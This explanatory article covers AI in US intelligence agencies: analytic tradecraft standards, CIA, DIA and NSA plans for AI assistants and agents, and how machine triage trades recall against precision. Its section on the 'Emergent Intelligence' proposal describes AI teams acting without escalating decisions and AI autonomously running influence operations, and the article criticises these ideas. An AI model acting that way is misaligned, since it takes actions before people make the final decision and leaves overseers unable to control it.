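# Human-AI teaming in intelligence agencies, from drafting aids to supervised teams of agents

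## Intelligence analysis and the standards a finished product must meet

In human-AI teaming, intelligence officers and AI systems share the work of turning secret and public information into assessments for governments, and each depends on what the other produces. Agencies already use AI to sort incoming material and to help write, and some have announced plans for officers to supervise teams of AI agents. They are adding these systems to a process that people have run for decades under written rules. Most of what governments have published about that process comes from the United States.

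The US intelligence community consists of 18 organisations. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is the best known, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the rest. They collect raw reporting, such as an intercepted call, a satellite image or an informant's account. A finished intelligence product is an assessment that analysts have written, reviewers have approved and an agency has sent to policymakers or commanders. Its author is often an all-source analyst, who combines information from human sources, intercepts, imagery and open sources.

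### One question, from tasking to delivery

Suppose officials in Washington want to know whether a hostile state is preparing to move a missile brigade to its border with a US ally. The president, the National Security Council and the major departments set intelligence priorities, and issue coordinators work with them to identify the information they need, according to *How the IC Works*, the intelligence community's public guide.

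Collectors then choose how to get the information. They might schedule a satellite pass over the garrison, intercept the brigade's radio traffic, question a recruited officer, or search local social media for photographs of trains. Little of the material arrives ready to read, so specialists have to translate messages, interpret images and put informants' reports into context.

The analyst decides what the material means. For example, imagery might show that the brigade's fuel trucks have left the garrison, an intercept might mention a booking of rail wagons, and an informant might report that officers have had their leave cancelled. A redeployment would explain all of this, but so would the army's annual spring exercise. The analyst weighs the two explanations, asks collectors for evidence that would distinguish them, such as whether the missiles are still in their shelters, and writes a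 draft. The draft opens with a key judgment, which is a main conclusion with a likelihood or confidence level attached.

The draft then goes through coordination, in which other offices with a stake in the subject read it and challenge its claims. NSA analysts may object that it relies too heavily on one ambiguous phrase in the intercept. A specialist in military transport may know that the wagons on order cannot carry a launcher. Managers then review the text and decide whether the agency will endorse it. The finished item may go into the President's Daily Brief or to a commander. Intelligence agencies do not recommend policy, so the recipient decides what to do about the brigade.

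A National Intelligence Estimate, the community's most formal joint product, cannot pass through these steps as quickly as a short item on one brigade. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) traced how the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme was produced. One or two national intelligence officers, senior specialists on the National Intelligence Council, draw up terms of reference, and other agencies comment on them. A drafter, often on loan from the CIA, writes the text. Each agency reads it separately, then their representatives meet and go through it line by line. The Iran estimate took several such rounds, each lasting days. The heads of the agencies give final approval. An estimate can include alternative views, but the Congressional Research Service (2006) noted that readers understand its conclusions as the official position of the Director of National Intelligence.

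Meeting these standards takes time, which analysts do not always have. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) found that the main drafters had less than a week to write, and less than two days to coordinate, a kind of paper that can take months. Most participants first saw the draft and the most sensitive reporting just before or during the only in-person meeting. The CIA concluded that reviewers probably focused on wording and sourcing at the expense of the argument. The review's verdicts should be read with caution, because it was ordered by Director John Ratcliffe, a Trump appointee, and Trump had long attacked the assessment. The timetable is a more straightforward matter, and it is relevant to tools meant mainly to save time, since faster drafting does not help reviewers who have only two days to read.

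Joint work on assessments has lately been under strain. Around the November 2026 midterm elections, Reuters reported that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025, in a story The Straits Times ran as *‘Little lily pads’*. The CIA replied that it "participates fully". One intelligence official told Reuters that the CIA had begun co-authoring some assessments again in recent months, according to the version excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*.

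### What Directive 203 requires

The tradecraft standards, meaning the rules for sourcing, reasoning and expressing uncertainty, stand chiefly in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods.
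2. Express uncertainty and explain its causes.
3. Separate reported information from the analyst's assumptions and judgements.
4. Assess plausible alternative explanations, such as the spring exercise.
5. Address what matters to the reader and what follows from the analysis.
6. Argue clearly and logically, with the main message first.
7. State whether the judgement has changed since earlier products, and why.
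8. Make the most accurate judgement the information allows, without dodging hard ones for fear of being wrong.
9. Use maps, charts and images where they convey something better than text.

Standard eight also covers whether the reader receives the message the analyst meant to send. The 2007 Iran estimate shows how hard that is to achieve. It opened with the judgement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and a footnote limited "nuclear weapons program" to weapon design and covert uranium work. The definition excluded Iran's declared civil enrichment, which worried the White House most. Treverton found that the footnote was overlooked in the uproar over the opening clause, although the estimate's main findings held up.

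Under ICD 203, the head of each agency must ensure that its products meet the analytic standards and must run a programme to evaluate those products. ODNI conducts reviews across the community, and an analytic ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias or politicisation.

People still disagree about whether a given product complies with the standards. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 products from the previous decade because they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of politics. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them, and an internal review agreed. The announcement named three of the products but did not specify which tradecraft standards they had broken. *Pulling Reports Playing Politics*, by Stabile, examined one, on women in white supremacist violence, and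 argued that its analysis was strong and its withdrawal political. In a statement headed *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), Senator Mark Warner objected to the role of political appointees and said that intelligence professionals must make such judgements. Both sides appealed to the same standard of independence. A checklist cannot settle that dispute, which limits what a software-generated score can show about whether a draft complies.

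The current version of ICD 203, which James Clapper signed in January 2015 as Director of National Intelligence, does not mention AI. ODNI's later directive on AI, ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, refers the question of analytic bias back to ICD 203. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argued that the standards suit a world of scarce, secret information and long written reports, and that analysts should also have to disclose the data fed to an AI system, the prompts they used and their reasons for choosing a model. The standards may change, as by April 2026 ODNI's web page *Intelligence Community Directives* carried a notice that the community's policies were under review.

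### Likelihood and confidence

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the estimate's producers, what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour, which startled the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. He told the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) and proposed tying a few phrases to numerical ranges.

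The Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires analysts to express likelihood using one of two sets of terms. A product that mixes the sets must carry a disclaimer.

| Term | Alternative | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
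| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The probability bands are wide and set by convention. Kent put "probable" at about 75 per cent, give or take 12, so his range for the word extended higher than today's.

Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen, while confidence reflects how well supported the judgement is, which depends on the amount and quality of the reporting and how well the analyst understands the subject. Someone who has tested a coin can say with high confidence that heads has an even chance. In the brigade's case, an analyst might put the chance of a move at 60 per cent on the word of one informant. If good imagery and intercepts then arrive and the estimate is still 60 per cent, the analyst's confidence in it should rise.

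ODNI forbids a product to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence. "We have high confidence that the brigade will probably move" leaves the reader unsure whether confidence or likelihood is high. The analyst should write that the brigade will probably move within two weeks, and then state separately that confidence in this judgement is low because it rests on a single informant. Confidence and likelihood are not fully independent, however. "Almost certain, with low confidence" would puzzle readers, since an analyst with so little evidence should not assign a probability near 95 per cent.

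ICD 203 lists what analysts may base confidence on but does not define "high", "moderate" or "low". The 2016 assessment on Russia defined the terms in an annex. High confidence generally meant good information from multiple sources, and moderate meant credible and plausible information without enough corroboration. The agencies still disagreed about how much confidence to place in the judgement that Vladimir Putin had "aspired" to help Trump win. The CIA and FBI chose high confidence, while the NSA chose moderate, citing the limited sources. In its 2025 review, the CIA agreed with the NSA's choice because the assessment had emphasised a single supporting report that contained an ambiguous clause, which one senior officer said "five people read it five ways". The CIA also called the assessment as a whole defensible and much of its tradecraft robust.

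### Showing the sources

A reader who doubts the claim about the fuel trucks should be able to find the image behind it. Under ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, the analyst must add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgement depends on one. The endnote must give the originator, a unique identifier, the date and the classification, among other details. It should point to the most original source that presents the information in usable form, so an analyst should cite an intercept report rather than a summary of it.

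Because endnotes do not show how far to trust a source, ODNI also requires source descriptors, which are short accounts of whatever affects a source's quality. A descriptor for the informant might record that he works at brigade headquarters, that his earlier reports proved accurate and that he wants money. ODNI strongly encourages a source summary statement as well, which covers the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, where they conflict, and which matter most to the key judgments.

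In a crisis an agency may send a product without full sourcing, but must reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days. If the analyst cites something that may vanish, such as a web post or a phone conversation, the agency must keep a record of it, normally for at least a year. ICD 206 applies to types of product that agencies designate, but ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) extended its requirement for proper sourcing to all analytic products.

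Provenance is the record of both where a statement came from and what people or machines did to it on the way into a product. ICD 206 covers origin well, but it does not require endnotes to record who or what translated or condensed a report before the analyst read it.

### Language models, retrieval and agents

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage, then trained further to follow instructions. When asked whether the brigade is about to move, it builds an answer piece by piece, adding a likely continuation of the text so far. This process does not check sentences against documents, so the model can write a fluent statement about the fuel trucks that no report supports and attach a plausible report number to it.

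Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual remedy. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, then gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. An analyst can then check the answer against the cited passages. However, the search may miss the one report that mentions the spring exercise, or the model may misstate a passage it cites correctly.

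An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools. The model might generate a search request for recent imagery reports, which software runs. It then uses the results to query a database of past rail movements, and continues in this way until it has a draft. Someone who asks a model one question gets one answer, but an agent also chooses where to look and when to stop, unless a person supervises those choices.

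### Three ways to be wrong

Kent opened his essay with a briefing officer describing a photograph. The officer says that there is a new airfield, that it is almost certainly military, and that its owners will probably lengthen the runways sooner or later. The first statement reports what the camera recorded. The second is the officer's inference about something knowable. The third is about something nobody can know, because the owners may not have decided yet. Kent used these distinctions to classify statements, but they also help classify mistakes.

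A false fact is a statement that the evidence does not support. For example, a draft might include the claim that a brigade's fuel trucks have left when the cited image shows another unit's garrison. A reviewer who opens the source can catch the error, if the endnote leads to the right place.

An inference can be flawed even when every cited fact is correct. For example, an analyst might correctly report that a brigade's trucks have gone, wagons are on order and leave has been cancelled, then conclude that the brigade is redeploying without considering an exercise that could also explain these facts. Checking the endnotes won't reveal the error. A reviewer has to know about the exercise or ask what else could explain the evidence. Retrieval mainly helps prevent false facts and does much less to prevent flawed inferences, since a model can cite three reports accurately and still draw the wrong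 conclusion from them.

Real failures often mix the two. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a presidential commission concluded that US agencies had been "dead wrong" in nearly everything they had judged before the war about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. A Senate study, which Treverton also cites, faulted the CIA's leadership for not encouraging analysts to describe the reporting accurately, challenge their assumptions or fully consider alternatives.

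A sound judgement can still turn out to be wrong. An analyst may weigh good evidence properly and put the chance of a move at 70 per cent, yet the brigade stays where it is. The general may have changed his mind, or the ally may have seen the warning and reinforced the border, so that the move no longer made sense. Judgements made at 70 per cent should fail three times in ten, so we can learn almost nothing about the analyst or the drafting tools from one miss. A careless judgement can also come true by luck. Telling the two apart takes a long record, in which between 55 and 80 of every hundred judgements that an analyst calls "likely" should come true.

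## What agencies have announced, from drafting assistants to supervised agents

### The CIA's timetable

On 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said that all of the agency's analytic platforms would have AI "co-workers" built in "within the next couple of years". He was speaking in Washington at an event hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. He described the co-workers as a classified version of generative AI that would help with basic tasks, according to a Politico story that appears in Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026).

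Those tasks include drafting key judgments, editing for clarity and comparing drafts against tradecraft standards, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The assistants would also help with triage (sorting incoming material by likely importance) and flag trends for analysts to examine. Ellis added that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", which is hard to reconcile with having it draft key judgments. If an assistant's opening line on the missile brigade says that a move is "likely", the draft already contains an estimate of 55 to 80 per cent. An analyst who only improves the wording has accepted that estimate, whether or not she has formed one of her own.

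Ellis said that within a decade the CIA will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner", and officers will manage teams of AI agents to increase the speed and scale of their work. This is a bigger change than introducing assistants, because an analyst can read all of an assistant's draft before using it. An officer in charge of several agents would also be supervising searches and intermediate steps, and might look at only some of them. Politico quoted Ellis as saying that "human beings are the ones making key decisions". The extent of human control depends on which decisions the CIA counts as key, which is unclear from press accounts of the speech.

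Ellis also said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. Politico reported that the agency tested 300 projects, for tasks such as translation and processing large datasets. A project under test may never reach an analyst, so the figure shows how much the CIA was experimenting with AI. Neither outlet reported how many of the projects officers now rely on.

In February 2026 Israel Soong, of the CIA's Office of AI, said the goal was for machines to do triage overnight and for officers to spend 80 per cent of their time thinking. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, SCSP's summary of the event it hosted in April, contains a similar hope that AI will relieve officers of routine sifting and leave them more time for critical thinking and mentoring. To know whether it has reached 80 per cent, the CIA would need to measure how officers divide their time now and decide whether checking a machine's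 summary against the original reports counts as thinking.

Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, set no dates for the assistants or the agents when he spoke on 30 June. He said the CIA would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", because nobody can offer a risk-free approach to new technology. That attitude suits a search tool, which an office can quickly switch off if it fails. It suits assessments less well, because a corrected version can't undo what a president did after reading the first one.

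Most of the progress Ratcliffe reported was in purchasing. He said that before he took over, the CIA needed up to 24 months on average to acquire a technology for use across the agency, then at least nine more for a security assessment. The agency now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months, and he said it had made nearly 400 in half a year. He did not say whether the six months include the security assessment. The figures also do not show whether any of the purchases made intelligence assessments more accurate.

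Ratcliffe also described how the CIA has turned its Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which keeps cybersecurity, data and infrastructure but gives up offensive cyber and open-source work. A new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of contact. The most useful part for analysts may be what he called a "data sprint" to standardise the agency's data and make it easier to find. An assistant that answers from retrieved documents can't help with the brigade if the rail reports are in a database it cannot search.

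Ratcliffe told the same audience that "only people can decide which path to follow". At the SCSP summit, Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, applied that principle more practically: he wanted analysts to experiment widely with AI but keep unrefined outputs away from policymakers. According to SCSP, he also argued that the true measure of success is scalability and completeness. However, an agency could do well on both and still send out more wrong judgements than before.

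### The first AI-generated report

Ellis disclosed in an April speech that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts of the speech disagree about how much people contributed to the report.

Government Executive reported simply that the CIA had used AI to generate the report, as did Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, a slightly different edit of the same story. Politico called it the agency's first "autonomous intelligence report", and trade briefs such as OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies* repeated the phrase. SCSP, which had hosted the speech, called the report "AI-assisted". Semafor made the strongest claim eight days after the event, in *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), but wrote further down that the report "may be" the first with no human involvement.

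All of these outlets paraphrase Ellis on this point, so a reader cannot tell whether "autonomous" was his word or a reporter's.

"Autonomous" and "assisted" could both describe the same event. Suppose an officer asks a system for a report on rail traffic near a garrison. The system finds the material and writes the text, and an editor reads and releases it. Some people might call that autonomous because no person wrote the text, while others might call it assisted because people ordered and approved it. "Without human involvement" is a much larger claim, because it would mean that nobody reviewed the text before it went out. Ellis said in the same speech that people would stay in the process, so Semafor's headline is the least likely reading.

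It is also unclear what kind of report this was. An attendee's blog post, Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), described it as a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs spies. If that is right, the machine may have produced raw reporting, such as a write-up of what an informant told his handler. Such a report has to be faithful to the source and protect his identity, but unlike a finished intelligence product, it doesn't need a key judgment. The blog is weak evidence, though. Its author wrote that the CIA had doubled its reporting on foreign technology, but listed this in a table as a 200 per cent increase. None of the other accounts mentions the directorate.

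The accounts also omit what the report was about, which model produced it, which sources it drew on, who checked it, and whether any policymaker received it. Without those details, the announcement shows that the CIA has generated a report with AI at least once, but not that the report was any good.

### A proposal for teams that decide without escalating

Four months before Ellis's speech, the CIA's professional journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published a much more ambitious account of officers and machines working together. In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) proposed replacing the traditional sequence of collection, processing, analysis and dissemination with a network of human-AI teams that would do all four at once. They call what such teams would produce "emergent intelligence".

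The article carries a disclaimer that the views are its authors' and not the government's. Rachel Grunspan had retired from the CIA, where she directed Digital Futures in the Directorate of Digital Innovation, and her two co-authors worked in the same part of the agency. Ratcliffe has since renamed that directorate and narrowed its role. Grunspan and her co-authors acknowledged that their concepts "rely heavily on substantial advances" in AI. They called for research to begin, but set no dates and reported no trials.

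They divided the change into three phases. In the first, "Laying the Foundation", AI automates repetitive tasks and makes data more accurate. Officers move from collecting and processing material by hand to overseeing the systems that do it, verifying the output and fitting it into larger decisions. This is fairly close to what Ellis later promised for the next couple of years.

In the second phase, "Collaboration", officers and AI develop hypotheses together. The AI would consolidate information from many sources and "synthesize new data to fill gaps". That should worry anyone who has to meet the tradecraft standards. Suppose cloud hides the brigade's garrison for three days. A model could estimate from earlier weeks where the fuel trucks probably were. The estimate might be useful, but it is an assumption, and ICD 203 requires analysts to keep assumptions apart from reported information.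 Analysts would have no image from those three days to cite in an endnote. Grunspan and colleagues did not explain how a team would mark such data or keep later analysts from mistaking them for observations.

The third phase, "Strategic Architecting", goes beyond analysis. AI would monitor world events and develop strategies, and teams would create influence operations. The AI "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities to influence adversarial behavior", while people concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions. These roles seem hard to reconcile, because software that exploits an opportunity by itself has acted before anyone made a final decision about it. They are compatible only if someone has approved a whole class of actions in advance, and the paper does not describe such an approval.

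Throughout, teams would act within their missions "without needing to escalate decisions". The model is General Stanley McChrystal's "Team of Teams", which pushes decisions down to small, closely connected groups so that they can react quickly. Grunspan and colleagues still wanted the teams to follow a shared strategy under human oversight. Whether the idea is sound depends on what a team is deciding.

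If the brigade team wants another satellite pass over the garrison, the request uses few resources and does no lasting harm if it proves pointless. If the team has to wait for several managers to approve it, they could miss the trains' departure.

But a team that sends out a key judgment without coordination would never hear the transport specialist's objection that the wagons cannot carry a launcher. The proposed remedy is for AI systems to manage the flow of information between teams and pass insights to whoever needs them most. The routing software would then have to identify wagon types as relevant to a question about missiles, and the team may have gone wrong precisely because nobody had made that connection. Coordination also gives agencies a chance to disagree on the record, as the NSA did over one judgment about Russia's interference in the 2016 election.

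The team may also want to act against an adversary, for example by planting a rumour so that the general believes his plan has leaked. Under the National Security Act, covert action to influence events abroad needs a written finding by the president, which the team cannot supply itself, however quickly it works.

The comparison with McChrystal's methods also does not carry over easily to analysis. Soldiers who raid a house learn that night whether the information was good, but analysts who judge that a country has stopped work on a weapon may wait years to find out. A team of analysts left to itself would therefore get little of the feedback that makes such independence safe.

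In *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, Russo (2026) objected to the whole direction of the proposal because he thought it blurs the line between analysis and advocacy. He pointed out that US intelligence exists to inform decisions without recommending policy, and that ICD 203 forbids analysts to shape their work for advocacy. He did not object to AI that strengthens sourcing or tests assumptions, but he feared that AI would become the excuse for redefining intelligence as a means of intervention.

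Having the same team do both analysis and covert action is a problem, even though the CIA has conducted covert action for most of its history and ICD 203 governs analytic products, not operations. A team that had spent months trying to keep the brigade at home would also be assessing whether the brigade was likely to move, so it would have a stake in the answer. And if the brigade stayed put, nobody could say whether the forecast had been wrong or the operation had worked, which would spoil the long record needed to judge the team's accuracy.

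### The Defense Intelligence Agency's stages

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces all-source intelligence for the Pentagon and military commanders, is moving in smaller steps. It already has a chat tool, ChatDIA, on its top-secret network, according to *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (Collins, 2026). Speakers at the SCSP summit described US Indo-Pacific Command pairing technical experts with operational staff so it could deploy tools like ChatDIA in as little as three months.

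In March 2026 the DIA introduced a Digital Modernization Accelerator, a permanent organisation that brings its AI efforts together. In August its chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, said the agency was in the middle of a 90-day sprint to build its first enterprise-wide AI platform, according to ExecutiveGov, which cited Federal News Network. The sprint should have finished by the end of November.

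Kinney also said that the DIA was updating ChatDIA to support agents. It is adopting the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems such as databases. The agents will work with legacy data first and move to particular missions later. That order makes sense because the DIA could give agents old reports on a past crisis and compare their findings with what analysts concluded at the time and with what actually happened. In ExecutiveGov's account, Kinney did not promise such a comparison.

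He acknowledged that the DIA is still weighing how agents should interact with one another, which he called a "tradecraft" question that needs more work. ICD 203 does not help answer it, because its standards were written for human analysts and apply to the analytic product.

In July, Eric Miller, the DIA's senior adviser for open-source intelligence, said AI would help analysts sift tens of millions of pieces of data. Sending out the resulting reports would be "another automated process", he said, because an agency making more products has to get them out faster (Edwards, 2026, *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions*). He may have meant only formatting and distribution. Even so, if machines speed up the work before and after review, reviewers will have more to read and less time to read it.

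### The NSA's new mission centres

The NSA is reorganising itself around five missions: AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. The Washington Post first reported the plan on 13 September 2026, citing current and former officials. The director, General Joshua Rudd, had told senior staff about it the week before. According to the Spanish version of the Post's article, Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), the head of each centre will in effect have the powers of a deputy director. The NSA did not respond to the Post's request for comment, so nearly everything known about the plan comes from people who spoke anonymously.

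The Post could not establish whether the NSA's new centres would replace its existing divisions or sit on top of them, but Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that they would replace the existing directorates. Officials expected the change to begin in October, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*. The target for full capacity was January 2027, according to Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*.

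That is quick for an organisation of more than 30,000 people. A current and a former official told Matishak that Rudd and his deputy know the change will "break things". One former official said the leadership planned to rush into "reversible decisions" in case it was wrong, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*. The agency allowed two years to roll out its previous restructuring, in 2016, and a former official said the broader effort remains unfinished.

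It is unclear how the unit will affect analysts, because the name "AI centre" doesn't show whether it will build tools for the rest of the NSA, study other countries' AI, or do both. The NSA has rolled out a desktop AI tool called "Ask Mary", according to Post reporting relayed in RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026). Collins said the agency is also exploring AI for triage.

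### Other agencies, allies and news since September

Pressure to adopt AI also comes from above. President Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered the agencies to acquire and deploy it faster. Two months earlier Hansell (2026), the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, had told a House subcommittee that adopting AI was a "no-fail mission" for the military's intelligence agencies. This pressure may make officials hesitate to report that a tool doesn't work.

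The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, has set up a task force to evaluate the return on its AI investments and find duplicated work. The FBI lists 139 uses of AI, and an internal board reviews the risk of each. Both agencies' chief AI officers gave these details in the August remarks that ExecutiveGov reported. The director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs US spy satellites, said in May that AI was entering every mission portfolio. He also said the agency does not seek to replace people with machines (NRO, 2026). Collins said Osiris, which helps analysts search and sort open-source material, is in use across all 18 intelligence agencies.

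Semafor noted that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI by 2024. Sir Richard Moore, its former chief, told the SCSP summit that AI shortens the time between picking up information on a battlefield and acting on it. SCSP's summary of his remarks includes no programme or deadline.

At the Billington Cybersecurity Summit, Ellis said that the CIA was bringing in its largest class of operations officers in 20 years, according to Aaj Tak's *CIA कर रही है 20 साल की सबसे बड़ी भर्ती*. He wants the workforce to be leaner and more technical within five years. He expects officers to be running teams of AI agents within ten years, so many of the people now joining would supervise them.

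On 24 November 2026, news outlets reported a cyberattack on an unclassified system that CIA and ODNI analysts use for open-source work. Nextgov reported that the intruders were believed to have used ARTEX, a tool that automates attacks with a language model, though their identity and exact method remained unclear. The material was public, but IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* quoted security specialists who warned that analysts' searches could reveal what the United States is watching and where its blind spots are. The planned assistants would hold more than searches, since a log of an analyst's exchanges with one could include her question, her draft and the explanation she had decided to rule out.

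### Promises and tools in use

The dates for the CIA count forward from Ellis's speech in April 2026.

| Agency | Stage | Date promised | What is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | AI assistants in all analytic platforms | About 2028 | One AI-generated report; more than 300 projects in 2025, with the number in regular use undisclosed |
| CIA | Officers managing teams of agents | By about 2036 | Still a plan |
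| DIA | Platform for the whole agency | 90-day sprint, under way in August 2026 | ChatDIA on the top-secret network |
| DIA | Agents on legacy data, then on missions | No date given | ChatDIA update for agents under way in August 2026 |
| NSA | Mission centre for AI | Start in October 2026, full capacity in January 2027 | "Ask Mary" desktop tool |
| National Reconnaissance Office | AI in every mission portfolio | No date given | Integration under way, according to its director |
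| FBI | Case-by-case adoption | No date given | 139 listed uses |
| All 18 US agencies | Open-source search and sorting | Already available | Osiris |
| MI6 | AI in intelligence work | No date given | In use by 2024, with few public details |

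## How machines sort incoming material before an analyst sees it

Triage exists because agencies collect far more than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imaging company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Bredenkamp (2026), in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, told Congress that the volume of data reaching the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which she directs, will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Any judgement on machine sorting has to take into account that some of what a machine misses is footage nobody would have watched anyway.

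### From intercept to alert

Suppose the NSA records a phone call in which a railway clerk confirms a wagon booking near the missile brigade's garrison. The call may pass through six steps before an analyst hears of it.

The first step is ingestion, in which software stores the recording with its date, place and origin and converts it into a form that other programs can read. The place matters as much as the content. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, Bredenkamp's predecessor, said in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that detecting an object is little use without knowing precisely where on Earth it is.

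Software then transcribes and translates the call. According to a 2026 commentary in The Cipher Brief, the NSA's language programme identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, which lets analysts narrow millions of intercepts to the relevant fraction. Mistakes at this step affect later searches. The Russian word *platforma* can mean a flat wagon or a station platform, and if the software translates it as a station platform when the speaker meant a wagon, a search for military rail transport may miss the call.

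The next step is detection. A program assigns topics to text, such as "rail transport", or marks objects in an image, such as fuel trucks. A ranking program then scores each item by how well it matches what analysts have asked for, and analysts don't see anything that scores below a set threshold. A language model may summarize the remaining items. Finally, the system sends an alert. At the NGA, tip-offs go to other systems and to collectors as well as to analysts, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* (GEOINT, or geospatial intelligence, comes from imagery and maps). An alert about the wagons could therefore prompt a new satellite pass over the garrison. If the ranking program scores the call below the threshold, the agency may miss out on that pass too.

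### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of important items that a system finds. Precision is the share of flagged items that turn out to be important.

If 1,000,000 items arrive and 500 of them matter, a system that finds 95 per cent of those 500 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag 475 important items and 9,995 unimportant ones, or 10,470 in all. Recall is 95 per cent, and the 25 important items it misses go unread. Precision is only 4.5 per cent because unimportant items vastly outnumber important ones, so even a 1 per cent error rate produces thousands of false alarms.

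Analysts now have about 1 per cent of the original material to read, but they have to open about 22 flagged items for each one that matters.

A single accuracy figure would hide all of this. The system in the example sorts 99 per cent of items correctly, but a useless system that flagged nothing would score higher, at 99.95 per cent.

The agency can change the balance by moving the threshold. The middle row of the table below is the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates. The loose setting finds 99 per cent of what matters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, while the strict setting finds 80 per cent and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent.

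| Threshold | Important items found | Important items missed | Items to read | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 495 | 5 | 50,470 | 1.0% |
| Middle | 475 | 25 | 10,470 | 4.5% |
| Strict | 400 | 100 | About 1,400 | 29% |

Moving from the middle setting to the loose one catches 20 more important items but gives analysts 40,000 more items to read. At a minute an item, that takes more than 660 extra hours. An office watching for a missile attack might accept the extra work, while one that follows grain exports probably would not. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many misses the agency will tolerate, and the right number depends on the subject. A better model can reduce both the misses and the reading, but it will still need a threshold.

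### NGA Maven

NGA Maven handles the detection step for imagery and video. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to spare people from watching drone footage for hours. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, recalled in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) that these people got tired and missed things.

NGA Maven is distinct from the similarly named Maven Smart System, a wider platform supplied by the software company Palantir. Maven Smart System displays the detections on a map with other data and helps commanders plan strikes. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

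Analysts mark objects in stored images, and developers train a detection model on those labels. The model then scans new imagery and returns possible matches for people to check. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, published as *Transforming Terrain*, Whitworth said the objects can be as small as one part in five million of the field of view, a figure he kept deliberately imprecise.

The published figures on NGA Maven mostly describe its size and speed. In May 2025 it had 20,000 active users, and the NGA was receiving "millions of detects" a day (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). By March 2026 it had more than 30,000 users, and military commands reported that it had cut the time to detect an object by up to 80 per cent in some cases (Markham, 2026, *National Security Space Programs*). Whitworth also said that analysts went through 40 per cent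 more imagery in one year with its help (Defense Daily, *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*).

None of these figures measures recall or precision. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, then proposed judging the year's progress by how quickly the models run, which does not show whether they repeatedly miss the same objects.

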